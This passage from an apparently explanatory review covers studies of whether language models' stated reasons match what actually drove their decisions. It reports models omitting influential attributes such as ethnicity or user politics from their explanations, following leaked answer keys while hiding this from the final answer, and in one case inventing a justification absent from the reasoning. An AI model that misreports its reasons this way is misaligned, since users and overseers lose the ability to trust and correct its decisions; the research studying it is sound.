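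Following the rule doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. GPT-6.1-sol had the explicit rule but still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid outputs on pairs where four human raters all saw the same conflict between criteria. Each verdict followed from the model's scores, but those scores disagreed with the raters'. Pan, Xia and colleagues recommend having the model score the criteria and computing the verdict in code. Their experiment tests whether models can apply a rule, but not whether a model changes its decision after someone edits a rubric it wrote.

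*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests how reasoning models respond to edits, but it uses free-text reasoning instead of scores. The researchers collected 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the argument's conclusion differed from the one the model had reached in its own reasoning.

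A model counted as faithful only if its original reasoning and answer agreed, its reasoning and answer after the insertion agreed, and the inserted argument changed either the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer. The model could change its position partway through if it identified the flaw that justified the change.

Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of cases failed. The share of faithful cases ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, the share was lowest on code (24.2%) and maths (28.1%) and highest on legal questions (70.2%). The most common failure was an inconsistency after the insertion, such as accepting the flawed argument and then giving the original answer without explaining why. Han and colleagues suggest that this happens more in maths and code because a solution only works if the model fixes the error, while a legal question can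 have several defensible arguments.

A model that points out the flaw and returns to its original answer has responded well, but the third condition counts the case as unfaithful because neither the reasoning nor the answer reaches a new conclusion. This affects the exact failure rate, but Han and colleagues found that a lack of any change caused fewer failures than inconsistency did.

Larger models were not always more faithful. The rate rose from 42.0% to 73.3% between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but fell from 32.1% to 27.5% between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The rate also seemed to depend on training. MiMo-7B fell from 60.1% after training on example responses to 46.3% after further reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Olmo-3-7B fell from 61.4% to 50.9% between the same stages. Han and colleagues suspect that the reward caused these drops, because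 it doesn't depend on whether the reasoning supports the answer.

The main results leave out closed models because their providers often prevent users from editing the reasoning. Han and colleagues tried adding the flawed argument through the conversation instead, but the models frequently treated it as something the user had written.

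## Does the attribute a model names match the one that drove its choice?

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually get a recommendation and a short reason, such as "choose A because it is safer", with no rubric behind it. Somov and colleagues could edit a rubric and see whether the grade changed, but a one-word reason has no parts to edit. Researchers can instead compare the stated driver, which is the attribute the chatbot names, with the behavioural driver, which is the attribute that best explains the choice under a statistical model fitted to many of the chatbot's similar choices.

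### Recovering weights from choices

Suppose a language model has to choose between two drugs, A and B, each with a low, medium or high level of efficacy, safety and durability. A researcher shows it hundreds of pairs and records each choice. Differences between the drugs count in levels, so +1 on safety means that A is one level safer. A logistic regression then finds the attribute weights that make the recorded choices most likely, assuming that:

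P(model chooses A) = sigmoid(b + sum of weight × difference)

The constant b accounts for any general bias towards the option labelled A, and it is zero in this example. Suppose the regression gives the invented weights below, and in the next pair, drug A is more effective and more durable than drug B but less safe.

| | Weight | Difference (A − B) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
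| Safety | 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Durability | 0.6 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Total | | | +0.9 |

The sigmoid of 0.9 is 0.71, so the regression predicts a 71% chance that the model chooses A. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour, which makes it the behavioural driver. Without the difference in efficacy, the chance of choosing A would be 35%. Durability also favours A, but without it the chance would still be 57%. The model therefore names the driver if it answers "A, because of efficacy", but not if it answers "A, because of durability".

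The attribute with the largest weight isn't always the one that drove the choice, which was also true in the reward models that Wang, Mu and colleagues studied. They took their weights from inside the network, while the regression estimates them from the choices alone.

Estimating the weights also requires attributes that vary independently. If the safer drug were always the more durable one, no number of choices could separate the weight on safety from the weight on durability. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) therefore uses fully randomised candidate profiles. A weighted sum of the candidates' attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores that Google's Gemini 2.0 gave them. With a fit that close, the model behaves as if it were adding up weighted attributes, though it may compute the scores in some other way. Researchers can't compare the estimated weights with the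 true ones unless they have trained known weights into the model.

### How often the two drivers match

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni applied this method to choices between drugs, public policies and software. Each option had four attributes, each set to low, medium or high. The drugs, for instance, differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the one that would most improve a patient's outcome over five years. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model replied with one line giving its choice and the attribute it named as most important, such as "A. Safety".

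They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without thinking. For every model, setting and theme, they fitted a regression to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones. Each problem appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the labels A and B, and each model answered each version three times.

The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems. A rule that gave every attribute equal weight predicted 69.2%, and one that counted the attributes on which each option was better predicted 63.4%. The choices therefore followed stable and unequal weights. But the attribute the model named matched the one that drove its choice in only 61.0% of responses.

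Asking for scores identified the driver no more accurately than asking for a one-line answer. In a fresh conversation, the same model rated how decisive each attribute difference was, from 0 to 1, and Freedman and Toni took the highest-rated difference as its answer. This matched the driver in 61.3% of cases. The scores were more repeatable than the one-line answers across versions of a problem, though. Some models also seemed to rate an attribute's general importance instead of its role in the choice. When run without thinking, GPT-5-mini gave a positive score to nearly nine in ten attributes on which the two options were tied, even though a tied attribute can't favor either option.

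The models did not name attributes arbitrarily. In two control versions of the drug problems, the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these irrelevant attributes in 0.2% to 0.3% of responses, and according to the regressions, the attributes drove the choice in 1.1% to 1.6%. However, a model could avoid naming them just by choosing reasons that sound sensible for a drug.

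The result doesn't depend much on the form of the regression. A version with separate weights for one-level and two-level differences, and another based on looking up similar trade-offs, both gave match rates between 60% and 61%.

### What chance agreement would look like

Picking one of four attributes at random would match the driver 25% of the time, but that baseline is too low for judging the 61.0%, because a model that has chosen A will usually name an attribute on which A is better. In the worked example, only efficacy and durability favour A, so picking one of those two at random would be right half the time. If A were better on only one attribute, the model would almost always name the right one.

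Freedman and Toni don't report a chance rate, but their design allows a rough estimate. If low, medium and high levels were equally common, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would name the one that drove it 59% to 77% of the time. The lower figure assumes that the model always chooses the option that is better on more attributes, and the higher one that this count has no effect on its choice.

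The main measure lowers that range because it defines the driver by the choice the regression predicts, even when the model chose the other option. In the worked example, a model that unexpectedly chose B would probably name safety, but efficacy would still count as the driver. Choices differed from the prediction in 19.6% of responses. A model that always names an attribute favouring its own choice can therefore match at most 80.4% of the time, and one that names those attributes at random would match about 48% to 62% of the time.

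The observed match rate of 61.0% is near the top of that range. The true chance rate is probably nearer the middle, since the models often chose the option that was better on more attributes. Their answers may therefore contain some information about which attribute drove the choice, but not much on average. The 39.0% of responses that didn't match are also weaker evidence of false reports than they appear, because about half of them could come from choices the regression failed to predict.

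A further test, on cyber-security plans for a hospital, avoids this problem by defining the driver from the model's actual choice. The plans had six attributes, and by the same calculation, random naming would be correct 41% to 59% of the time. Without thinking, GPT-5-mini named the driver in 64.4% of responses, which is better than chance, and Qwen3-14B did so in 56.0%, which is within the chance range.

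### Close calls

A mismatch matters less when two attributes contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni measured the margin between the largest and second-largest contributions in favour of the model's actual choice. In the worked example, this is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The named attribute differed from the behavioural driver in 42.0% of responses in the quarter with the smallest margins, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. For the separate scores, the rate fell from 55.3% to 18.8%.

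In many of the mismatches, therefore, two attributes contributed almost equally, and the regression could also be wrong about which contributed slightly more. But some of the fall would occur even if models named favourable attributes at random, because the margin tends to be large when only one attribute favours the choice, which leaves only one sensible attribute to name. The remaining 11.0% are more likely to be real mismatches, because in those cases one attribute clearly contributed more than the others.

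### Removing the stated reason

When the attribute the model names differs from the one the regression identifies, either could be wrong. Freedman and Toni tested this with counterfactual edits in 314 such cases. They removed one attribute from both options or set it to medium for both, then checked whether the choice changed. The cases came from GPT-5-mini choosing drugs, Qwen3-14B choosing policies and Ministral-3-14B choosing software, all without thinking.

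| Edit | Choice changed after editing the behavioural driver | Choice changed after editing the stated driver |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The attribute identified by the regression usually had more effect on the choice than the one the model named. If the model's reports had been right and the regressions wrong, the named attribute would usually have had more effect. This is better evidence than the match rate because it doesn't depend on a chance rate or on assuming the regression is right.

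Some choices would have changed without any edit. In the main experiment, about 27% of pairs of responses to the same problem favoured different options, though only the presentation and the random sampling varied. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone. The stated attribute may still have had some influence, and in many of these cases it was probably the second most important attribute.

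### Thinking before choosing

Thinking raised the match rate for three of the four models. The table averages the results over the three themes. Its last column divides the match rate by the share of choices the regression predicted correctly. This estimates how often the model named the attribute that drove its choice when the regression had predicted that choice, assuming the model always names an attribute that favours the option it chose.

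| Model | Thinking | Choices predicted | Named attribute matches | Estimated match when the choice was predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Off | 87.5% | 69.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | On | 85.5% | 78.2% | 91% |
| GPT-5-nano | Off | 82.6% | 47.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5-nano | On | 80.2% | 63.5% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 83.4% | 60.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 81.5% | 69.0% | 85% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Off | 77.1% | 56.3% | 73% |
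| Ministral-3-14B | On | 65.3% | 43.6% | 67% |

Random naming would give 59% to 77% in the last column. With thinking on, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B are clearly above that range, so the attributes they name seem to reflect something real about their choices. GPT-5-nano without thinking does no better than a model that names any attribute that favours its choice. The overall rate of 61.0% does not show this difference.

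Ministral's match rate fell by about 13 percentage points with thinking on, but its choices also became much harder to predict. Unpredictable choices lower the match rate whether or not the reports are accurate, so the drop doesn't show that thinking made its reports much worse. Ministral's two settings were also separately trained versions of the model, so differences in training could explain part of the drop. For the GPT-5 models, "off" meant minimal reasoning effort and "on" meant low effort, so the comparison doesn't show what longer reasoning would do.

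### Rankings over many decisions

A model could misreport individual choices and still describe its general priorities well. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models choose among five hotels with randomised prices, guest ratings and other features. They compared the features each model gave as reasons with each feature's effect on its recommendations. The rank correlations were between 0.59 and 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The results were similar whether the models gave their reasons before or after choosing.

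Most of this agreement could come from two obvious features. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. A model that always gave "rating" or "price" as its reason would get the top of the ranking right even if it couldn't identify what decided any particular case. The models' reports were less accurate for features with smaller effects. They rarely mentioned a large number of reviews, which raised the chance by 8.3 points, and mentioned the hotel's brand too often, given that belonging to a chain lowered the chance by only 1.8 points.

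Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, found much weaker agreement. Nine models predicted outcomes such as a person's income or a diabetes diagnosis from tables of named attributes in 15 datasets. Each model also ranked the attributes by importance. The researchers then removed the attributes one at a time from the whole table, ranked them by how far the model's performance fell, and compared this ranking with the model's own.

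On the income data, which had 14 attributes, one model gave no usable ranking. Correlations for the other eight ranged from −0.54 for Mistral-7B to 0.55 for Gemma-4B, and none was clearly different from zero. Results varied just as widely on the diabetes data, where a small DeepSeek model scored 0.95 and GPT-4.1-mini scored −0.10.

These low correlations are poor evidence that the models misreported their reasons, because the models were asked how important each attribute was "for predicting the target variable", not which attributes they had used. GPT-4.1-mini answered that question well for diabetes, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual statistical association between each attribute and the diagnosis.

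Accuracy is also a flawed measure of behaviour, because it can stay the same when predictions change. Suppose removing age changes 20 of a model's 100 predictions, making ten correct ones wrong and ten wrong ones correct. Accuracy doesn't change, so age appears unimportant even though it determined a fifth of the predictions. A regression on the predictions themselves, like the one Freedman and Toni used, would avoid this problem. Some falls in accuracy were also too small to rank reliably. On the income data, their standard deviation for GPT-4.1-mini was about one percentage point.

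### Reporting the cost of mistakes

A model's priorities may also concern mistakes, such as whether it is worse to miss a disease or to diagnose one that isn't there. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition. They separately asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The two answers together reveal the relative cost of each mistake. If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

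diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed case

Suppose a model puts the probability of a disease at 20% and still diagnoses it instead of ruling it out. If the model is minimising expected loss, it must treat a missed case as at least four times as bad as a false alarm, because diagnosing has an 80% chance of being a false alarm and ruling the disease out has a 20% chance of missing a case. Yamin and colleagues estimated these losses, including the loss from deferring, from many decisions, using a regression similar to the one for attributes. They then prompted the models to state the losses.

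| Model | Decisions explained by stated costs | Decisions explained by fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

All the models overstated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient helped two models only slightly, and DeepSeek-R1's stated weighting of the two errors then explained even fewer of its decisions (32.4%).

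The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions they were then used to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time in some of the medical areas, which a low cost of deferral can explain without showing much about how the model compares the other two mistakes. Still, a model that nearly always defers should be able to state a low cost for deferring, and GPT-5's stated costs with minimal reasoning did not match three-quarters of its decisions.

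The costs also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues included each model's own probability estimate in the decision prompt, the models deferred less. Fitted costs then explained every decision by GPT-5 with high reasoning. A small change to the question can alter the priorities behind a model's decisions, so the model may have no single set to report.

### Principles stated in general

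Economists call the choices people say they would make stated preferences, and those inferred from their actual choices revealed preferences. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, that made the model choose between two principles. They then gave it concrete scenarios in which each option fitted one of the principles, and measured:

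deviation = |share choosing the principle in scenarios − share choosing it in general|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten general questions but follows it in half the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. For GPT-4.1, it ranged from 0.203 on questions about fairness to 0.617 on questions about returning favours and similar behaviour. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

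Some of these deviations aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. To save five people, it chose to swerve a car into one person but refused to swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation, but the general question hadn't mentioned sacrificing two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the scenarios, the model had to choose a partner itself, in the role of Peter or Kate. It could have answered accurately about people in general without committing to a choice in either role.

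GPT-4.1 failed more clearly in the same scenarios when only the decision-maker's gender changed. It chose the more attractive partner as Peter and the higher-income partner as Kate. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and financial stability, without mentioning gender.

Forcing a choice between two principles can also produce a preference where the model has none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values those models favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. Some of the tests also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". The models gave these neutral answers to general questions between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

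The stated rankings predicted forced choices in the dilemmas much better when the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could be neutral in the dilemmas too, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the researchers allow. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and for the Claude models the agreement fell.

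Freedman and Toni also forced an answer by asking for the single most important attribute. If efficacy and durability had almost equal weight in a model's choice, its answer could not show that, so some of the 42.0% disagreement on the closest choices may come from the form of the question. Asking for the two most important attributes, or for a rough weight for each, would allow an answer that describes a close call accurately.

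## Do explanations leave out attributes that mattered?

Freedman and Toni asked a model which of four attributes mattered most, after writing all four into the problem. A CV or a loan application also contains details that nobody listed as attributes, such as a name, and these can affect a model's decision without appearing in its explanation.

### How an unlisted attribute affects the scores

An attribute with no weight of its own can still affect a decision by changing the scores given to the listed attributes, as in the earlier example of a nurse with a woman's name.

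In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in the applicant's stated ethnicity. The applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. When he was listed as Caucasian, the model called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When he was listed as African American, it called the same income strong and approved the loan. Both explanations discuss income, as a lender would expect, so neither looks suspicious on its own.

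A weighted sum would not have prevented this. Suppose a lender weights income at 0.6 and credit history at 0.4, and approves totals above 0.5. Two applicants differ only in ethnicity, and both score 0.5 on credit history. If the lender scores the same income 0.3 for one and 0.8 for the other, their totals are 0.38 and 0.68, so only the second is approved because of ethnicity, even though the arithmetic is correct.

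An unlisted attribute can also change how much a listed one counts. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* found no significant effect of demographic group on candidates' average scores, but the model weighed the same characteristics differently for different groups. Both can be true if, for example, each year of experience adds four points for men and two for women, but women start ten points ahead. A man and a woman with five years' experience would both score 20, but with ten years, the man would score 40 and the woman 30.

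Models can still rank candidates differently by ethnicity when names are deleted. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle sociocultural markers. Résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers consistently ranked highest, and those with Indian or Malay markers tended to rank lowest. The pattern appeared both when models compared candidates directly and when they scored and shortlisted them.

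### Comparing effects with mentions

The gender swap in the nurse-hiring question is one example of a more general method. Matton and colleagues measure how much each part of a question affects the answer, then compare that with how often explanations mention the part. They call these parts concepts, which can be attributes of a person, such as age, or details of the situation, such as the location.

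A helper model, GPT-4o, first lists the concepts in a question, along with each concept's current value and a plausible alternative. It then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and, ideally, everything else the same. The model under test answers the original and each rewrite 50 times, explaining its answer each time.

The causal effect of a concept is the difference between the answers before and after the change, averaged over the changes tried:

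effect = average of Σ P(answer, changed question) × ln[P(answer, changed question) / P(answer, original question)]

This sum over the possible answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. In the nurse question, GPT-3.5 chose candidate A 26% of the time before the swap and 70% after it, so the effect of gender is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. Small samples make such estimates noisy, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to all the questions in a dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

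GPT-4o also labels whether each explanation presents the concept as a reason for the answer. The concept's mention rate is the share of explanations that do. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between a concept's effect and its mention rate. It is close to 1 when the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative when they mostly mention concepts that mattered less. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

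In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5, effect | GPT-3.5, mentions | GPT-4o, effect | GPT-4o, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
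| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o always mentioned what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answer, and never mentioned their wealth, which affected it a lot. GPT-3.5 almost never mentioned wealth either, though wealth also influenced its answer. It scores much higher only because the concept it did mention also had a large effect.

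The models' answers were partly due to caution, which they didn't mention in their explanations. Both almost always answered "undetermined" and said the evidence was ambiguous. But when GPT-4o removed the men's wealth from the question, both models often chose the man asking for help, although the evidence was no clearer. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models refuse to choose when a question mentions social identity.

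### Scores from an earlier generation of models

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from a social bias benchmark and 30 patient cases from medical licensing exams. The bias questions came from Turpin and colleagues, who had added weak evidence that a model could use to justify a stereotyped answer. The table gives the average scores with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
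|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

These models are all more than two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The intervals also overlap too much to establish a ranking.

Explanations also left out influential concepts on medical questions, not only on questions about social bias. One question describes a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder who collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asks for the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival ("alert and oriented") had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answers, at 0.32. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state, but they always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

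As a check, the researchers looked at five of the bias questions that have a clear answer, where they expected faithful explanations. All three models scored 0.95. However, the score is a correlation, so it is high when one concept has by far the largest effect and the explanations always mention it, whatever else they omit. One of the five questions asks which of two men was asking for directions. Changing the men's races had an effect of 0.20 on GPT-3.5's answers, and its explanations never mentioned race, but the model still scored 0.94 on this question. The figures for individual concepts are therefore more useful than the overall score, and Matton and colleagues consider the pattern of omissions at least as important.

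### Searching for biases that nobody listed

Thirty questions are too few to detect a bias that changes a few percent of decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automatic search for such biases and ran it on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using 1,336 to 2,500 applications per task.

For each task, OpenAI's o3 reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might matter, without seeing the tested model's responses. A second model writes two versions of each application, one that promotes the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. A third model rejects attributes whose rewrites seem to change anything else. The tested model then decides on both versions of a small batch of applications. The search drops attributes that look unlikely to show an effect and tests the others on more applications.

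An attribute counts as an "unverbalized bias" if changing it shifts decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other, and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

The first condition is necessary because a model's answers vary from run to run, so one changed decision is weak evidence. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of loan applications, a model approves only the formally worded version 70 times and only the casual version 30 times. The bias is 4 percentage points. If wording had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The search tests many attributes, and some would pass an ordinary test by luck, so it uses a stricter threshold. With 100 attributes, it divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 100, which gives 0.0005.

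The janitor's two applications would prove little on their own for the same reason. But across 1,490 such pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where its decision changed.

The search found 52 such biases across seven models from five developers, with an average size of 3.4 points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minority applicants. The search also found biases that earlier manual studies had not covered. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was formal in tone or suggested good English. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, preferred Spanish speakers for a technical job that didn't require Spanish.

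Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave it to others to decide whether a shift is unfair. They tested only one job description, for software engineering, so the preference for women they found may not hold for other jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several studies that found the same preference, but reports that it may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job descriptions.

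They also tested the search on biases they had planted. They told a Gemma model to favour or disfavour an attribute, and either keep this out of its reasoning or state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases, got the direction right for all 34, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

Under the second condition, dismissing an attribute counts as mentioning it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographics in its reasoning, and in loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a model's decisions depended on ethnicity anyway, its explanation would be false, but the search would not report the bias. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can remove real biases in this way. Finding few biases in a model that mentions many attributes is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are complete.

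### Preferences picked up from messages and tools

An explanation can also leave out the influence of the user's opinions. An assistant that reads someone's emails might infer their politics and adjust its advice to suit them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models mention such adjustments in their reasoning, using 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

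In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue shows whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them. It is worded identically whether it appears in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a file lookup. The 5,000 prompts of this kind cover political views, ethics, expertise and two other kinds of preference.

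Their test is stricter than a check for mentions. The reasoning must state a decision to fit the answer to the preference, so noting that the user is conservative isn't enough. They also calculate how often a model follows the cue without recording that decision:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those record the decision, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

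All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The first difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for tool cues on every model. The effect of inference was still 13 to 14 points after the researchers allowed for how clear the models found each cue, so vague cues don't fully explain it.

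It is less certain that the cue produced all these answers. Each scenario has a cue for each side, so a model that ignored the cues and always took a side would agree with them half the time, and its reasoning would have no influence from the cues to report. The observed agreement rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without a cue, but some agreement could still be coincidence. If models attend less to tool output, coincidence would account for more of the agreement there, and the reasoning would look less faithful than it is.

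Instructions helped only some models. When the models were told to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap in unrecorded adoption between tool and user cues narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded adoption of user cues rose. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

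### Admitted in the thinking, missing from the answer

Even when a model's reasoning mentions an influence, the user may see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in responses from the 12 models in *Lie to Me*. The models had answered questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to.

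| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, someone who read only the answer would miss an influence that appeared in the thinking text. This share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and it also depended on the hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, 58.8% of responses mentioned it in both the thinking text and the answer. When they followed information from a source such as a leaked answer key, 62.7% mentioned it only in the thinking text.

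Many of these answers give no reasons. GPT-OSS-120B often replied with a single letter, and none of its 819 answers mentioned the hint. A bare letter doesn't give the user a false reason, but Young also found answers that did. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text supported the correct answer to a question about diabetes and catheters. Its visible answer supported the hinted option, with an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking text. Young read only about 60 cases closely, so it isn't clear how common such invented explanations are.

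The percentages also depend on a crude keyword search of both texts. Young calls the search conservative because it misses paraphrases, but some of the keywords, such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", also occur in ordinary reasoning, and thinking text that runs to thousands of words is more likely to contain them than a short answer. The search also counts a model that only repeats the hint, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted an attribute only if the model used it as a reason. Some models might have chosen the wrong answer even without the hint. These problems don't as easily explain the large differences between models, since Young used the same keywords for all of them.

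### Untested attributes and imperfect rewrites

These methods can detect the influence of an attribute only if a person or a model has proposed it for testing. GPT-4o chooses the concepts in Matton and colleagues' method, and o3 chooses them in the automatic search. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that any automatic search has this limit, but they note that people such as loan officers or recruiters could add attributes to the list. The search can also miss a listed attribute if its effect is small. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, it reliably detects only biases of about 4 to 5 points or more.

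The rewrites are another source of error, because they may not change exactly one concept. In one example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-4o had to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman but also swapped their genders, so the measured effect of race included the effect of gender. In another, it had to remove a patient's gender and deleted "man" but left "he". It also listed a heart patient's symptoms and his reason for coming to hospital as separate concepts, though both consisted of the same chest pain, sweating and nausea, so no rewrite could change one without the other. Matton and colleagues consider the rewrites good in general and suggest changing linked concepts together in future work.

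Arcuschin and colleagues rely on their quality check, which removed 42% of the suggested attributes and gave ratings within one point of human judgements 80% of the time. They also argue that accidental changes are unlikely to explain results that are consistent across thousands of applications, three tasks and several developers.

That argument is stronger for names and pronouns than for tone. In one of their loan pairs, the casual applicant has been "pretty good about handling" money and wants a nice vacation, while the formal applicant has been "diligently managing" his finances and wants a "much-needed" one. The formal version claims more care and a greater need, and the model may have responded to those claims rather than to the tone. If formal rewrites usually add claims like these, testing thousands more of them would not average out the error.

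Two newer methods give researchers more control over the rewrites. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) checks every rewrite before using it. In one example, a language model rewrites a text about a papaya to make the fruit firm but keep its colour, then labels the new text for both texture and colour. The rewrite is used only if the texture has changed and the colour hasn't. This check would catch a race swap that also swapped genders, if gender was one of the labelled concepts.

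*LIBERTy* (2026) generates its texts from a causal graph, which specifies how concepts affect one another. If education affects occupation in the graph, changing a person's education can also change their occupation. The researchers know when this happens, so they can compare an explanation with the known change. A real CV doesn't come with such a graph, so anyone using one in a test has to guess which details depend on which.

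## Can models be trained to report their attributes accurately?

When a chatbot says it values safety in drugs, it may be describing its own choices or repeating what most people would say. Researchers can tell these apart by giving a model priorities that nobody would guess and then asking it about them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 2024 models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

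### Preferences that common sense can't supply

The researchers invented 100 agents, each of which made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of decision had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The agent chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

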